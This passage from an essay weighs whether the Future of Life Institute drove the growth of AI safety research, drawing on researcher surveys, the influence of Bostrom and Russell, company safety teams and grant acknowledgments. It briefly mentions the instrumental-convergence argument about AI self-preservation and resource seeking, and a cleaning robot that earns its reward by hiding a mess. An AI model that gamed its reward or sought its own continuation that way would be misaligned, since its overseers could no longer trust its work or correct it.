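AI Impacts also defines safety research broadly, with examples that include policy, formal verification, and interpretability for the sake of safety and robustness, as well as work on long-term existential risk. Someone who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy could still want more work on verification and interpretability, just as they could sign FLI's 2015 letter. The survey's 70 percent is therefore much larger than the share of researchers who agree with Tegmark about the danger. In 2023, the median respondent put the chance that advanced AI leads to human extinction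 or something similar at 5 percent or more, depending on the wording, according to an AI Impacts post reproduced by DailyAI.

Low response rates could bias the results, since people who care about the future of AI may be more likely to answer. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys may also overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about what AI can achieve, and that wording can change the answers substantially. In 2023, for example, respondents gave a 50 percent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and the same chance that every occupation would be fully automatable by 2116, though the two events are nearly the same. Wording effects weaken the forecasts more than they weaken the trend in the question about priority, because AI Impacts kept that question's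 wording much the same.

Few surveys have tested whether researchers know the arguments. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI professionals for a 2025 paper and found that only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the term for the central argument of Bostrom's book, about self-preservation and resources. Yet 78 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with such concepts. Learning the arguments may persuade people, or people who are already worried may be more likely to learn them.

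Most of those who were concerned had not reached that view through the standard argument, or at least not under its usual name. This is evidence against the idea that Bostrom, Russell or Tegmark persuaded the field point by point. It is compatible with Tegmark's more modest aim in 2015 of making the subject respectable, because people can take a topic seriously without having read much about it.

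### Rival explanations

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* can't have had much direct influence on ordinary researchers if so few of them knew its main idea. Instead, it reached a few people with money and power. Musk's enthusiasm for the book led to his contact with FLI, and Sam Altman recommended it publicly in 2015, the year he cofounded OpenAI. Bostrom's influence therefore came partly through FLI, so the two can't be treated as competing causes.

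Russell had an authority within the field that Bostrom and Tegmark lacked. He coauthored the textbook from which many researchers had learned AI. He founded his Berkeley center in 2016 and published *Human Compatible*, his own book on the control problem, in 2019. The center recruited Michaud, a student who then went to Tegmark. Russell also wrote FLI's research agenda with Tegmark, so any credit for its effect belongs to both.

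Company safety teams are probably the strongest rival explanation for the field's growth from 2016 to 2022. In those years DeepMind and OpenAI published safety work at ordinary conferences, which made it a normal specialty with jobs. Large language models were also improving fast, and GPT-3 surprised many researchers in 2020. Other funders had far more money to spend than FLI did before Buterin's gift. Open Philanthropy, a foundation backed mainly by the Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz, gave OpenAI alone $30 million in 2017, more than four times what FLI paid out in its first round of grants.

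Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, found signs that working close to the technology also affects researchers' views. In August and September 2025, they interviewed 25 leading researchers from universities and from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Twenty named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks, but the academics were more skeptical than the company researchers about explosive growth. This could be because company researchers see new models first, and people who already expected rapid progress may also have been more eager to join the companies. The sample is small and deliberately chosen, and Krueger has graded companies for FLI's index, so the 20 out of 25 isn't a reliable estimate of how many researchers in the field share that concern.

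### Evidence that points to FLI

AI Impacts didn't ask its survey respondents whether they had attended an FLI conference, signed one of its letters or received its funding. Prominent researchers who became more worried about AI have mostly named other causes. Bengio credits ChatGPT, and Geoffrey Hinton has described concluding in early 2023 that digital networks might learn better than brains do.

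The best evidence of FLI's influence on the companies' safety work is in the acknowledgments of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four coauthors from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published in June 2016. The paper turned vague worries about AI into experiments that machine learning researchers could run, and it became one of the founding documents for the companies' safety teams. Its best-known example is a cleaning robot that earns its reward by covering up a mess. The acknowledgments thank FLI's 2015 grant program for supporting one of the six, Paul Christiano, who later led safety research at OpenAI and helped develop the method of training on human ratings that chatbots now rely on. They also thank FLI cofounder Viktoriya Krakovna for comments.

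Christiano was the right sort of recipient for the grants, but he had been writing about AI risk for years before FLI existed and would very likely have continued without it. Krakovna's concerns also predated FLI. Both were already convinced when FLI supported them, so neither case shows that it won over a skeptic.

FLI is best placed to test its own effect. In 2015 it chose 37 projects from nearly 300 applications, so some applicants must have only just missed out. Comparing how much safety research the narrow winners and narrow losers went on to do would show whether the grants made a difference or mostly paid for work that would have happened anyway. Nobody seems to have published that comparison, though a decade of conference papers would now make it fairly easy.
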